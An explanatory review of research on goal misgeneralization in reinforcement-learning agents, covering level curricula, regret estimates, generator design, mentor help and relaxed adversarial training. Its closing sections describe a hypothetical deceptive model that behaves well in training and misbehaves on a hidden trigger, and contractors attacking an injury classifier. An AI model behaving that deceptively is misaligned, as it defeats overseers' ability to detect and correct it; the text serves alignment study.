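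The dish experiments also tested how much the agent's own biases matter. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of object is. To make the dish easier to learn than the cheese, the researchers marked the cheese in one grid and the dish in six identical ones. When the dish also had only one grid, even domain randomization was somewhat robust at small values of $\alpha$. With more dish grids, domain randomization became much more likely to produce the wrong goal, while the curricula's performance hardly changed. The share of distinguishing levels was the same in these comparisons, so the outcome also depends on how prominent the proxy is in what the agent sees.

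### Wrong goals or plain incompetence?

A mouse that misses the cheese may just be bad at navigating. To rule this out, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested the agents on ordinary levels, and nearly all did well. The exceptions were the keys-and-chests agents trained with $\alpha = 1$, which had never seen a level with few keys and many chests.

They also scored the agents' behaviour in distinguishing levels by the proxy goal, which they had never used to reward the agents in training. Agents did well on the proxy goal where they did badly on the intended one. The agents could still navigate unfamiliar mazes, but they went to the corner or the dish. This is fairly convincing evidence of goal misgeneralization in the two cheese environments.

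A wrong goal is harder to detect in keys and chests, because there is no simple proxy score. The researchers instead recorded the average number of keys the mouse carried. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys has picked up some that it can't use. But the mouse collects a key whenever it steps on one, so some of the extra keys may just have been on its way. The trend across training methods matched the other environments, which makes a wrong goal the most likely explanation, but the number of keys distinguishes a wrong goal from an inefficient route less clearly than a trip to the wrong corner does.

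### What happens when the generator supplies no distinguishing levels

At $\alpha = 0$, neither PLR⊥ nor the main version of ACCEL, whose edits never move the cheese, can correct the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this version of ACCEL with three others to find out what an editor must be able to change. All four make twelve small changes to a level before testing it. They differ in whether those changes can move the cheese or, in the third environment, alter the numbers of keys and chests.

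In the main version, edits never move the cheese, so a single distinguishing level found by chance can fill much of the buffer with edited copies that are also distinguishing. A second version ends each sequence of edits by placing the cheese again, at random with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise in the corner. At $\alpha = 0.001$, about 999 in 1,000 edited copies of a moved-cheese level therefore have the cheese back in the corner. This version can create distinguishing levels from ordinary ones, which the main version cannot, but it did worse. Being able to multiply rare levels evidently mattered more than occasionally creating new ones.

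In a third version, each of the twelve edits has a one-in-twelve chance of placing the cheese again by the same rule, so about 35% of the copies keep their cheese where it was. The performance of this version was between that of the other two.

Only the fourth version, which always ends by moving the cheese to a random square, could correct the goal even at $\alpha = 0$. It filled the buffer with distinguishing levels at every value of $\alpha$ and with both regret estimates, but the edit had already moved the cheese in nearly every maze before the adversary scored it. In keys and chests, the corresponding edit chooses with equal probability whether keys or chests will be scarce, so about half of the edited levels are distinguishing regardless of the regret estimate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had expected this version to do about as well as training with $\alpha = 1$.

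The comparison suggests that a curriculum's editor should make two kinds of changes. Some should vary features that might separate the goal from a proxy, and others should leave those features alone so that a useful level can spread through the buffer.

### Do the distinguishing levels have to cover the whole maze?

In the experiments so far, distinguishing levels could have the cheese on any open square. A generator for a more complex environment would probably reach only some of the relevant situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues imitated this by confining the cheese in distinguishing levels to a $c \times c$ block around the top-left corner. With $c = 1$ the cheese is always in the corner, and with $c = 13$ it can be anywhere. They varied $c$ but always tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze.

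Domain randomization did badly for every block size. The curricula increased the share of the restricted distinguishing levels, and in some cases they produced agents that went to the cheese wherever it was in the maze.

The theorem doesn't predict this. If the moved cheese is always within a 5×5 block, a mouse could learn to fetch cheese inside the block and run to the corner whenever the cheese is outside it. This mouse would have no regret in any level the curriculum could reach. Some agents nonetheless fetched the cheese from anywhere, which must be due to how their networks generalize. Presumably "go to the cheese" is easier to learn than "go to the cheese, but only if it's near the corner". Shah and colleagues' CoinRun result, where agents trained with coins in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere, looks like the same effect.

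This is probably the most encouraging result for using level curricula in environments too rich to cover completely. A generator may not need to produce every situation in which the goals differ, as long as it produces enough of them to make the intended goal the easiest explanation of the reward. But the test measures a modest kind of generalization, from cheese in some places to cheese in others. There is no evidence here that moving the cheese would also teach an agent to ignore, say, its colour. And generalizing to new places worked only in some cases, so a designer would still need test levels from outside the training region.

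Even agents trained with cheese all over the maze could fail to reach it in some positions. For the corner maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained agent from each configuration and tested it in 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese. More advanced curricula and larger values of $\alpha$ generally gave agents that succeeded with more positions, but some agents still failed when the cheese was on particular squares. An average score can easily hide these failures. If an agent succeeds on 115 of the 122 squares, its success rate is 94%, but an adversary that knows the other seven can make it fail every time.

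These maps cover one wall layout and only the first of the eight runs for each configuration, so they can't show how common blind spots are. They do show that these agents had not reached the minimax-regret policy, which would have little regret wherever the cheese was. The adversary or the training must have been inadequate, because the mouse sees the whole maze, which rules out the hidden information that Beukman and colleagues blame for regret stagnation.

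### When a curriculum does worse than random levels

In keys and chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than plain domain randomization. With the exact optimum, ACCEL worked at every positive share. The two versions of ACCEL differed only in the regret estimate, so the estimate must be responsible for the worse result.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that a mouse is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance in a distinguishing level with only three chests. The highest return on record is then below the best possible return, so the level's regret is underestimated. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a mouse opens one chest per episode in such a level and has never opened more. The best possible return is 3, so its true regret is 2, but the estimate is $1 - 1 = 0$. In an ordinary level with ten chests and three keys, the same mouse might open two chests on average and once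 have opened three. The best possible return is also 3, so both the estimate and the true regret are $3 - 2 = 1$. The adversary therefore favors the ordinary level, even though the mouse's true regret is higher in the distinguishing level.

ACCEL then makes the bias worse by copying the levels that score well. PLR⊥ has the same bias to a lesser degree, since it only replays levels from the generator. Domain randomization doesn't use regret and at least trains on distinguishing levels as often as they come up. A more powerful search therefore helps only if the score it maximizes is roughly right.

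Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran PLR⊥ and two versions of ACCEL with adversaries that selected levels with a low return instead of a high regret. In the corner maze, for most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels in the buffers were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the levels that the corner generator draws. Regret-based adversaries quickly discarded such levels. The agents trained with low-return adversaries failed to learn the intended goal and also did badly on ordinary levels. The researchers suspect that these adversaries mostly chose levels where the agent never earned any reward, which gave it nothing to learn from. Dennis and colleagues had met the same problem when they trained for capability.

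### Why regret is hard to estimate

A shortest-path calculation is enough to find the best possible return in the two cheese environments, but the keys-and-chests environment needs much more computation. Each level has three of one item and ten of the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' solver tries every order in which the mouse could usefully collect three keys and open three chests, which makes 21,600 sequences per level. A level with ten keys and ten chests would have about $2 \times 10^{17}$. A cleverer solver could avoid some of this work, but most interesting environments have no practical solver.

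One alternative is to train another agent to find the best return. PAIRED does this with a single rival agent, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using a separate network. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more thorough method called FARR, which trains a fresh policy for every level whose regret it needs. This takes a lot of compute when training takes many steps. A rival may also learn the same proxy as the main agent. Then neither fetches the cheese, and the estimated regret is zero.

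Replay methods usually use cheaper scores that involve the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward. *Maximum Monte Carlo*, or MaxMC, resembles the max-latest estimate. It takes the highest return so far in a level and subtracts the critic's prediction, averaged over the episode. *Positive value loss*, or PVL, measures how much better the agent does than its critic predicted:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max(A_t,\,0)$$

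$A_t$ is an estimate of how far the outcome from step $t$ onwards exceeds the prediction, and $T$ is the episode length. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls PVL significantly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy, which is possibly poor, and describes misestimated regret as a fundamental challenge for the whole approach. Errors can lead an adversary to favour levels where the agent fails purely because of randomness, or to miss informative levels.

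In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested how well these scores identify useful levels. They used JaxNav, a simulated environment in which a robot navigates with a laser scanner, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly by success rate, from never solved to always solved. MaxMC did not correlate with how much the robot could still learn from a level, and correlated slightly with how often it already succeeded. PVL did a little better but was so noisy that levels the robot had already mastered often scored highly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic predicts poorly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. Regret worked well as a score when they could compute it exactly, as it did in the cheese mazes. Training on high-regret levels therefore seems sound, and the weakness is in the approximations.

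### Newer scores, and what they would do with a wrong goal

Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing levels by *learnability* instead. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$ and zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, typically runs the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 most learnable. Half of the training levels then come from this set for a while. Sampling for Learnability beat PLR and ACCEL in four environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) later adopted the same score.

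In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) keep PVL but add the error of a model that predicts what the agent will see next, arguing that regret also depends on how well the agent understands its environment. They also favour levels that seem to help with other levels. After equal numbers of training updates in grid mazes, their agents solved 22% more unfamiliar mazes than ACCEL's agents did.

Mead and colleagues object that PVL gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than expected, although it usually does worse than expected on hard levels. They add that MaxMC can't identify a hard level until the agent has had at least one very good episode on it. Their own score, *Maximised Negative Advantage*, measures missed opportunities. At each point in an episode, it takes the highest value the critic predicts over the next few steps, including rewards along the way, and subtracts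 what the agent ends up with. This gives a lower bound on regret if the critic is accurate. An overly optimistic critic can give unsolvable levels high scores, so they set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

All three groups wanted more capable agents, and their main benchmarks measure how many unfamiliar levels an agent can solve. These results don't show whether the new scores would help correct a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability in this context. They thought it might help to the extent that it leads to training on distinguishing levels.

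The definitions allow a rough prediction. Suppose a mouse is in a maze with the cheese 20 steps away, but it always runs to the corner and has never reached the cheese in that maze. Suppose also that its critic has the same misconception as the critic in CoinRun and predicts a return of 0.95 throughout, wherever the cheese is.

| Score | Value for this level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact regret | 0.981 | The best possible return is 0.981 and the mouse gets 0 |
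| Max-latest | 0 | The highest return so far is 0 |
| MaxMC | −0.95 | The highest return so far is 0, but the critic predicts 0.95 |
| PVL | 0 | The episode never goes better than predicted |
| Learnability | 0 | The mouse never succeeds |
| Cho and colleagues' regret estimate | Prediction error only | PVL adds nothing, and moving the cheese hardly changes how the maze works |
| Maximised Negative Advantage | 0 | The score would be positive, but the mouse has never solved the level |

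Only exact regret identifies levels where the agent consistently pursues the wrong goal. Maximised Negative Advantage comes close, because the critic predicts a reward that never arrives. But the rule that screens out unsolvable levels also screens out these levels, because the two kinds look the same. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* similarly describes learnability, in its appendix, as problematic for difficult but feasible levels.

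In practice, a mouse in training behaves less consistently. It takes some random steps, and in a small maze it will occasionally bump into the cheese. If one attempt in 50 reaches the cheese by the shortest path, the max-latest estimate for that level jumps from 0 to about 0.96. That may be why this crude estimate did reasonably well in the two cheese environments. In keys and chests, one lucky step isn't enough, because the mouse has to open several chests quickly for the record to approach the true optimum.

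Learnability responds less to a lucky success. A level with $p = 0.02$ has a learnability of about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a level that the mouse solves half the time. The level might still be chosen later in training, once the mouse has mastered the ordinary levels and their scores are close to zero. But Sampling for Learnability draws a new set of levels at each refresh, and at $\alpha = 0.00001$ a set of 5,000 has only about a 5% chance of containing a distinguishing level. If it contains one, the method drops that level at the next refresh. PLR⊥ and ACCEL can keep a rare level for as long as its score stays high, which is an advantage when the aim is to correct a goal.

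One could test these predictions with little effort by running the newer scores in the existing maze environments at small values of $\alpha$. The exact solver would measure how often each score misses a distinguishing level, and the check against the proxy goal would show whether better performance on capability benchmarks carries over to learning the intended goal.

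## Widen the generator when its parameters cannot express the needed levels

The curricula that corrected the mouse could all move the cheese out of the corner, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues had built that variation into the generator or the edits. In the yellow-diamond maze, no parameter setting could show whether the mouse was pursuing the colour or the shape. The designer then has to change what the generator can produce. The main options are to add a parameter by hand, to vary the agent's task along with the level, to have a language model write levels as code, or to train the agent inside a learned simulation.

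### Adding a parameter by hand

In the diamond maze, the designer could let the target's colour vary. If some training levels contain a red diamond and a yellow line, a mouse that goes for yellow gets no reward there, and a regret-maximizing adversary can keep choosing those levels. The reward function can stay the same, since the program has the diamond's location. This option also has the best evidence. In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, agents learned the intended goal because a researcher had added a variation by hand.

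However, the designer has to suspect the proxy first. A designer who finds ten features that always accompany the reward needs ten new parameters, with code to draw and edit each one, and any feature the designer misses stays fixed. This is manageable in a maze, but a household robot's environment may have too many such features to list.

### Varying tasks and levels together

An agent that always has the same task can succeed by pursuing a proxy that happens to fit that task. If the task changes, the same level can require different behaviour. For example, in a room with a ball and a red square, an agent that always goes to the ball will fail whenever it is told to go to the square.

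*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) introduces ATLAS, a method that builds a curriculum over such pairs of tasks and levels. The levels are grids of up to six rooms with keys, balls, squares and doors. Each task is a *reward machine*, a small flowchart whose arrows carry conditions such as "the agent is in front of a ball". A program checks which conditions hold in the agent's current view and follows the matching arrows. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the program reaches the final box. The agent also receives the flowchart as input, so the intended goal is now to do whatever the task specifies.

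Most random pairs of a task and a level are unsolvable, because the task may involve a red door when the level has no doors. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Domain randomization trained mostly on unsolvable pairs, and its agents solved almost none of the test problems. PLR⊥ and ACCEL did far better. Unsolvable pairs have no regret, so they dropped out of the buffer, and the solvable share rose to nearly 100%. ACCEL could edit both the task and the level, for example by adding a step to the task or moving an object, and it did significantly worse without either kind of edit.

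When the researchers restricted tasks to objects present in the level, 83.4% of pairs were solvable and domain randomization caught up with the curriculum. The curriculum's advantage therefore came mainly from finding solvable pairs. The experiments measured how many problems the agents solved, including 150 hand-designed ones, but not whether the agents that failed were pursuing a proxy.

ATLAS would probably help with the yellow diamond, since its tasks can specify colours and kinds of object separately. But somebody still has to write the vocabulary of conditions. If no condition refers to a feature, no task can reward the agent for distinguishing that feature from others.

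### Levels written by a language model

Code can describe far more situations than a list of parameters. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose a new task in plain English, based on an archive of earlier successes and failures. A language model then writes a Python program for the simulated world, the reward function and the conditions for ending an episode. If the program doesn't compile, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it. Another check discards tasks that aren't interestingly different from those in the archive. The system trains a simulated robot on each remaining task, and an automatic detector judges whether the robot succeeded.

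Faldor and colleagues wanted an endless supply of learnable tasks, and some of their choices would make it harder to correct a wrongly learned goal. They train a specialist agent for each task, whereas correcting a goal means training one agent on many levels with the same intended goal. Their filter for interesting tasks could also remove useful levels. They mention kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions as an example of tasks that are learnable but not meaningful. Yet moving the goal would show whether a robot had learned to kick at the goal or at a fixed spot.

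*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes DiCode, a system that trains a single agent to play Craftax, a demanding game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight. A language model receives an earlier level and the agent's success rates and writes a new level as a program. The model can change the terrain, the agent's starting equipment and some of the rules, such as how much damage an enemy does. It also chooses a goal for the level from achievements the game already recognizes. The agent receives the game's own reward, plus a bonus for reaching the level's goal.

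The designers added the bonus because agents otherwise ignored the level's goal and collected easy rewards such as food. This also misled the language model, because an agent could fail either when the level was too hard or when it wasn't pursuing the level's goal. The designers therefore set the bonus to at least twice the agent's average return in the ordinary game. An agent with the wrong goal would create the same ambiguity, but a bonus might not resolve it, because an agent that never reaches the level's goal never receives the bonus.

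DiCode agents reached an average return of 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the strongest alternative. They defeated one late-game enemy in 15% of test episodes, versus 0% for the other methods. These results measure capability, and DiCode's way of selecting levels may be poorly suited to correcting wrong goals. It builds new levels only from ones the agent solves at least half the time, and it replays levels according to their learnability. If an agent always failed a level because it was pursuing a different goal, that level would have zero learnability and DiCode would not build new levels from it.

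### Training inside a learned world model

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what an agent will see after each action, so the agent can train inside the predictions. Genie (2024), which Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite, is a related model that generates interactive environments.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) combined a world model with prioritized level replay. It used recordings of expert, mediocre and random play in seven games from Procgen, the suite that includes CoinRun. One network learned to predict the next image from the last four images and actions. A second learned from the same recordings to predict the reward and the end of the episode. A "level" in this system is a starting image from the recordings and a number of steps to imagine. The curriculum replays starting points where the agent did better than it had predicted. The agents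 did significantly better than agents trained with earlier methods on unseen levels of the same games.

Good results on unseen levels don't show which goal an agent has learned if those levels contain the same coincidence as the recordings. Suppose the recordings came from CoinRun with the coin always at the far right. Every imagined episode would then start from a level with its coin at the end. Even if the world model produced a coin in the middle, the reward network would have been trained only on levels with the coin at the end, so it might reward reaching the end. An agent that ran right would then have no regret. The reward network makes several predictions to estimate its uncertainty, and disagreement among them could flag an unfamiliar level. But the agent trains on their average, and all of them could be wrong in the same way.

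World models trained on internet data should contain fewer coincidences of this kind, because that data covers many more games and places. However, Güzel and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet shown such models to be useful for training general agents.

### Would a more capable adversary find the missing levels?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that goal misgeneralization becomes more dangerous as agents become more capable, but they are optimistic because the same progress should produce more capable adversaries. If they are right, these adversaries would be better at finding or constructing rare situations where the agent has high regret, and training in those situations would correct the agent.

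The Craftax experiments support part of the argument. Agents reached an average return of 48.55 when the largest of three language models wrote the levels, compared with 45.88 and 44.38 for the two smaller models. But when the largest model received neither an earlier level nor the agent's results, the return fell to 41.12, about the same as with no curriculum. The model's ability to write levels was useful only when it had information about the particular agent.

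A wider space is also harder to search. Faldor and colleagues concede that being able to generate infinitely many environments makes the search "potentially intractable, or even impossible". ATLAS worked when about one pair in 37 was solvable. If only one solvable pair in a thousand also separated the goal from the proxy, the search would have to find one pair in about 37,000. New kinds of levels also bring new distractions. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* warns that a level decided by luck can keep a success rate near one half, and so a high learnability score, even though the agent learns nothing from it. But a language model doesn't have to search blindly. A designer could ask it to list the features that accompany the reward and write levels that separate those features from the reward, which would automate much of the work of adding parameters by hand.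 This objection should weaken as language models improve.

It is harder to see how capability alone would supply the right reward. In a level with a red diamond and a yellow line, somebody has to decide which one should count. The original training levels don't settle this, and neither does the instruction to "reach the yellow diamond". DiCode avoids the problem by using only achievements that the game can already check, which also limits the goals it can set. OMNI-EPIC writes a new reward function for each task, so a mistake in the code becomes part of what the robot learns. An adversary that maximizes regret under a faulty reward function will get better at finding the faults as it becomes more capable. A better language model might guess what the designer intended correctly more often, but a person would have to check its guesses in these unusual levels.

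The generator may also have learned the same coincidence as the agent. This is most likely for a world model trained on recordings of the agent's own environment. A language model has learned from other material and could probably put cheese in the middle of a maze. But it may have learned the same coincidences as the agent when they are common in human work. Platform games often put the prize at the end, so a language model that writes a platform game may do the same. The overlap would be greatest if the agent and the generator were copies of the same language model.

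A small experiment in the corner maze could test this. The experimenter would give a language model the maze's code, tell it only that the mouse should reach the cheese, and count how many of the levels it writes have the cheese outside the corner.

### What an agent learns when no level separates the goals

Sometimes none of these options work, because nobody can simulate the situations that matter or say what to reward in them. A curriculum then can't penalize the proxy, as the zero-regret derivation shows. The goal the agent learns then depends on its network's biases and its training history.

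In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied both influences in small mazes. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one target each. Another 96 started as copies of those twelve and were trained again with a red or black target. For these 108 agents, the target was the only object in the training mazes, so either its colour or its shape was enough to identify it. They then tested every agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 episodes. Some of the test objects had a colour or shape that no agent had met in training.

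Brown and Young scored each object for each agent using three-quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Because the scores came from the agent's other choices, not its training history, this result shows that the agents had fairly consistent preferences, although training had never required any.

The agents generally went by shape more than colour, which fits earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. But the mouse in the yellow-diamond maze tended to prefer a yellow line to a red diamond, so it would be unwise to assume that an agent will go by shape without testing it.

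Agents also continued to value features of their first target after training on a second target that lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, agents valued that feature more strongly and valued the second target's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model of training. The vector $\phi$ marks which features an object has, $w$ holds the weights that training changes, and the matrix $S$ describes how prominent each feature is to the network. The object's value to the agent is $\phi \cdot Sw$. Training on a target $\phi_g$ changes the initial weights $w_0$ just enough to bring the target's value up to a fixed level $1/\tau$:

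$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi_g$$

For example, suppose that $1/\tau = 4$, all weights start at zero, and shapes are twice as prominent as colours. After training on a red cross, red is worth 0.8 and the cross shape 3.2. Given a blue cross and a red ring, the agent would then choose the cross about eleven times as often as the ring. If the second target is a black cross, its shape already gives it a value of 3.2, so training has to add only 0.8, of which 0.64 goes to the shape and 0.16 to black. Without the first stage, black would have been worth 0.8. Red is still worth 0.8 because the second stage doesn't lower it.

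The researchers fitted the model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The study used only one training run per agent and one kind of network.

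An agent that has already learned a proxy may keep it even after a curriculum starts. The persistence result makes this plausible but isn't direct evidence for it, because the second stage in the main analysis never penalized the agent for pursuing its first target, as a curriculum with distinguishing levels would.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

If situations where the intended and learned goals call for different actions first come up after deployment, the agent could recognize that the situation is unfamiliar and ask an expert what to do. Training then doesn't need to include levels that distinguish the two goals, but an expert who knows the intended goal has to be available when such situations occur.

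In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help. They trained the agent with the coin at the far right and tested it with the coin moved. The expert was a second agent, trained with moved coins, that chose the action whenever the first agent asked. In one set of methods, the agent asked when it was unsure which action to take. This improved the results, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It had learned to run past the coin, so it was not unsure when it got there.

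The researchers then used an anomaly detector, which compared either the screen image or the agent's internal representation of it with examples from training. This worked better, especially with the internal representation. But asking the expert for help at random moments worked about equally well, and clearly better than asking when the agent was unsure. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought in the expert earlier in the level.

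To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained help-requesting policies on the test levels themselves, which wouldn't be possible in practice. A policy that saw the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A policy that saw only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. It seemed to ask near ledges instead, where the coin often was. They conclude that the agent's representation doesn't include the coin at all. That fits the CoinRun critic, whose predictions didn't discernibly depend on the coin. But the evidence is indirect, and training a classifier to identify the coin from the representation would be a more direct test. If they are right, no method that relies on this agent's internal state can detect that the coin has moved.

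*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up benchmark by several of the same researchers, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, penalizing the agent for each step that the expert controlled. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than the best possible policies.

The agent in the benchmark doesn't interact with the expert before the test, so Danesh and colleagues choose between policies by simulating the situation in the training levels, with the agent as the expert and an undertrained version of it as the one who needs help. This is a sensible way to imitate incompetence, but it may be less suitable for wrong goals, since an undertrained agent struggles, while the CoinRun agent ran confidently past the coin.

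*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes a theoretical agent that weighs many possible models of its environment. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its estimate of future value falls to a set threshold. It also follows a mentor at random times, less often over time, so that it can explore safely. Such an agent could keep both hypotheses, that the coin earns the reward and that the wall does. But if it gave nearly all the weight to the wall, its estimate would stay above the threshold as it ran past the coin, so it wouldn't trigger a handover in time.

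## Train against descriptions of bad situations: relaxed adversarial training

A level curriculum is a kind of adversarial training, in which an adversary finds situations where a model does badly and the model then trains on them. Someone or something has to build each situation first, and some situations can't be built before deployment. In *relaxed adversarial training*, the adversary only has to describe the situation. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave badly in situations that fit the description, and training penalizes the model if so. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the idea, and Hubinger (2019) developed it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* during research at OpenAI.

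### What training on constructed inputs achieved

Even when people can build the bad inputs, finding enough of them is hard. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to make a language model continue stories without ever injuring a character. One model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier rejected any sentence that seemed to introduce an injury. Any injury the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe.

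The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. They then attacked it in three rounds and trained on the examples that fooled it. In the first round, contractors wrote examples by hand. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the third, contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score.

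This made the classifier about twice as hard to fool. Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the final one. With the tool, they needed 13 and 26 minutes. On ordinary excerpts, both classifiers missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, although failures this rare are hard to compare on a test of that size. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to a very cautious threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts without noticeably reducing the quality of the stories.

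Contractors mostly found borderline injuries, but the researchers could still construct blatant ones that the small classifier missed. They think many of the failures came from the classifier's limited ability, so the experiment is better evidence about how hard it is to find failures than about correcting a wrong goal.

### Inputs that nobody can construct

If a model fails purely at random, and deployment is just like training, a long clean record gives some reassurance. Hubinger considers a model that has behaved acceptably in all $n$ training steps and faces $m$ steps in deployment. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in deployment is

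$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean training steps, this is about 1% for a deployment of 10,000 steps and about 50% for a deployment of a million.

The formula no longer applies if the model can tell deployment from training. Christiano's example is a deceptive model, which behaves well in training so that it reaches deployment with its goal intact. It might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can check the factors with a single multiplication, but an adversary would have to find them to build the input. If someone publishes the factors, the model will probably come across them. A model could also wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven mathematical conjecture. The adversary then couldn't even show that a triggering input exists.

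The corner-seeking mouse poses a similar problem if the level generator can't move the cheese, although the mouse isn't deceptive. In the real maze, putting the cheese on another square easily fixes this, so the example below assumes nobody can move it.

### Acceptability and pseudo-inputs

The overseer checks only whether the model behaves *acceptably*, not how well it does its task. Christiano sets two requirements for what counts as acceptable. First, developers should be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward. Second, demanding acceptable behaviour in every case shouldn't make a hard task much harder.

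An acceptable system can still make honest mistakes or do nothing interesting. Hubinger suggests acceptability might include not deceiving people, or *corrigibility*, which roughly means letting people correct or shut down the system. For the mouse, walking to an empty corner when the cheese is reachable could count as unacceptable. A mouse that gets lost or sits still would then count as acceptable, and ordinary reward would have to teach it to navigate.

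The adversary's description is called a *pseudo-input*. It is a predicate, a condition that each possible input either meets or doesn't, so it defines a set of inputs. For example, "the cheese is somewhere other than the corner" covers a huge number of mazes, and the adversary doesn't have to produce any of them.

Christiano wants pseudo-inputs to make the adversary's task easy without making the model's impossible. If the adversary could propose "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", every model would fail, because the description already assumes the failure. Christiano's overseer gives a yes-or-no verdict on each description, so the rules must exclude ones like this. Hubinger instead weights each description by how likely it is to come true.

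### Splitting the probability of unacceptable behaviour

Let $M$ be the model, $x$ an input and $\alpha$ a pseudo-input from the allowed set $X_{\text{pseudo}}$. $C(M,x)$ means that $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$, and $x\sim\text{deploy}$ means that $x$ comes from deployment. Hubinger approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour by

$$P\big(C(M,x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\;\approx\;\max_{\alpha\in X_{\text{pseudo}}} P\big(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim\text{deploy}\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x),\,x\sim\text{deploy}\big)$$

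The adversary looks for the description with the largest product of two probabilities: the probability that a deployment input fits the description, and the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does.

Suppose the cheese will be away from the corner in 5% of deployment mazes, and the mouse walks to the empty corner, which is unacceptable, in 90% of those. The product for the description "the cheese is somewhere other than the corner" is $0.05\times0.9=0.045$. If the cheese is in the bottom-right corner in only one maze in 2,500, the product for that description is 0.0004 even if the mouse fails in all of them. The adversary therefore does better with the broader description.

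The product is the probability that the input fits the description and the model behaves unacceptably, so it can't exceed the true probability of unacceptable behaviour. It equals the true probability if the best description covers every input on which the model fails. If the model has several unrelated triggers and each description covers only one, the product underestimates the true probability.

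Estimating how often a description will come true requires a good model of deployment. Hubinger thinks the overseer can be quite uncertain about most descriptions, as long as its uncertainty doesn't keep the product high for every model. But a model that helps with these estimates may learn how deployment differs from training, and a deceptive model could use this to choose when to misbehave.

Estimating the model's behaviour is harder, because the overseer can't sample inputs that fit the description. Hubinger hopes this is still manageable. He assumes that input features the model can't detect won't affect whether the model behaves unacceptably, so the overseer needs to consider only features that the model can detect.

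This assumption suits the deceptive model, which has to recognize its trigger, but it may not hold for a mouse that has never learned to detect the cheese. Such a mouse makes the same moves wherever the cheese is, yet the cheese's position determines whether those moves are acceptable. A list of everything the mouse detects would leave out that position. Somebody who knows the intended goal would have to add it, as with the parameters of a level generator.

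### The training loop, applied to the mouse

In Hubinger's scheme, an *amplified* version of the model acts as both adversary and overseer. He mostly imagines a person who can consult the model while answering questions. A maze-running network can't answer questions, so for the mouse the overseer would be a person with analysis tools. One round of training would go as follows:

1. The adversary studies the mouse's network and proposes a description on which the mouse seems likely to fail, such as "the cheese is somewhere other than the corner".
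2. The overseer estimates how often deployment mazes will fit this description, say 5%.
3. The overseer judges from the network's internals how likely the mouse is to walk to the empty corner in such a maze. Nobody runs the mouse in one.
4. The product of the two estimates is the penalty. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty while also earning reward on ordinary levels.
5. The adversary studies the changed network and looks for a new description.

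The penalty is a single number, and Hubinger doesn't specify how to turn it into changes to the network's weights. One could treat it as a negative reward, but reinforcement learning usually needs many evaluations, and each would require the overseer to analyse a network.

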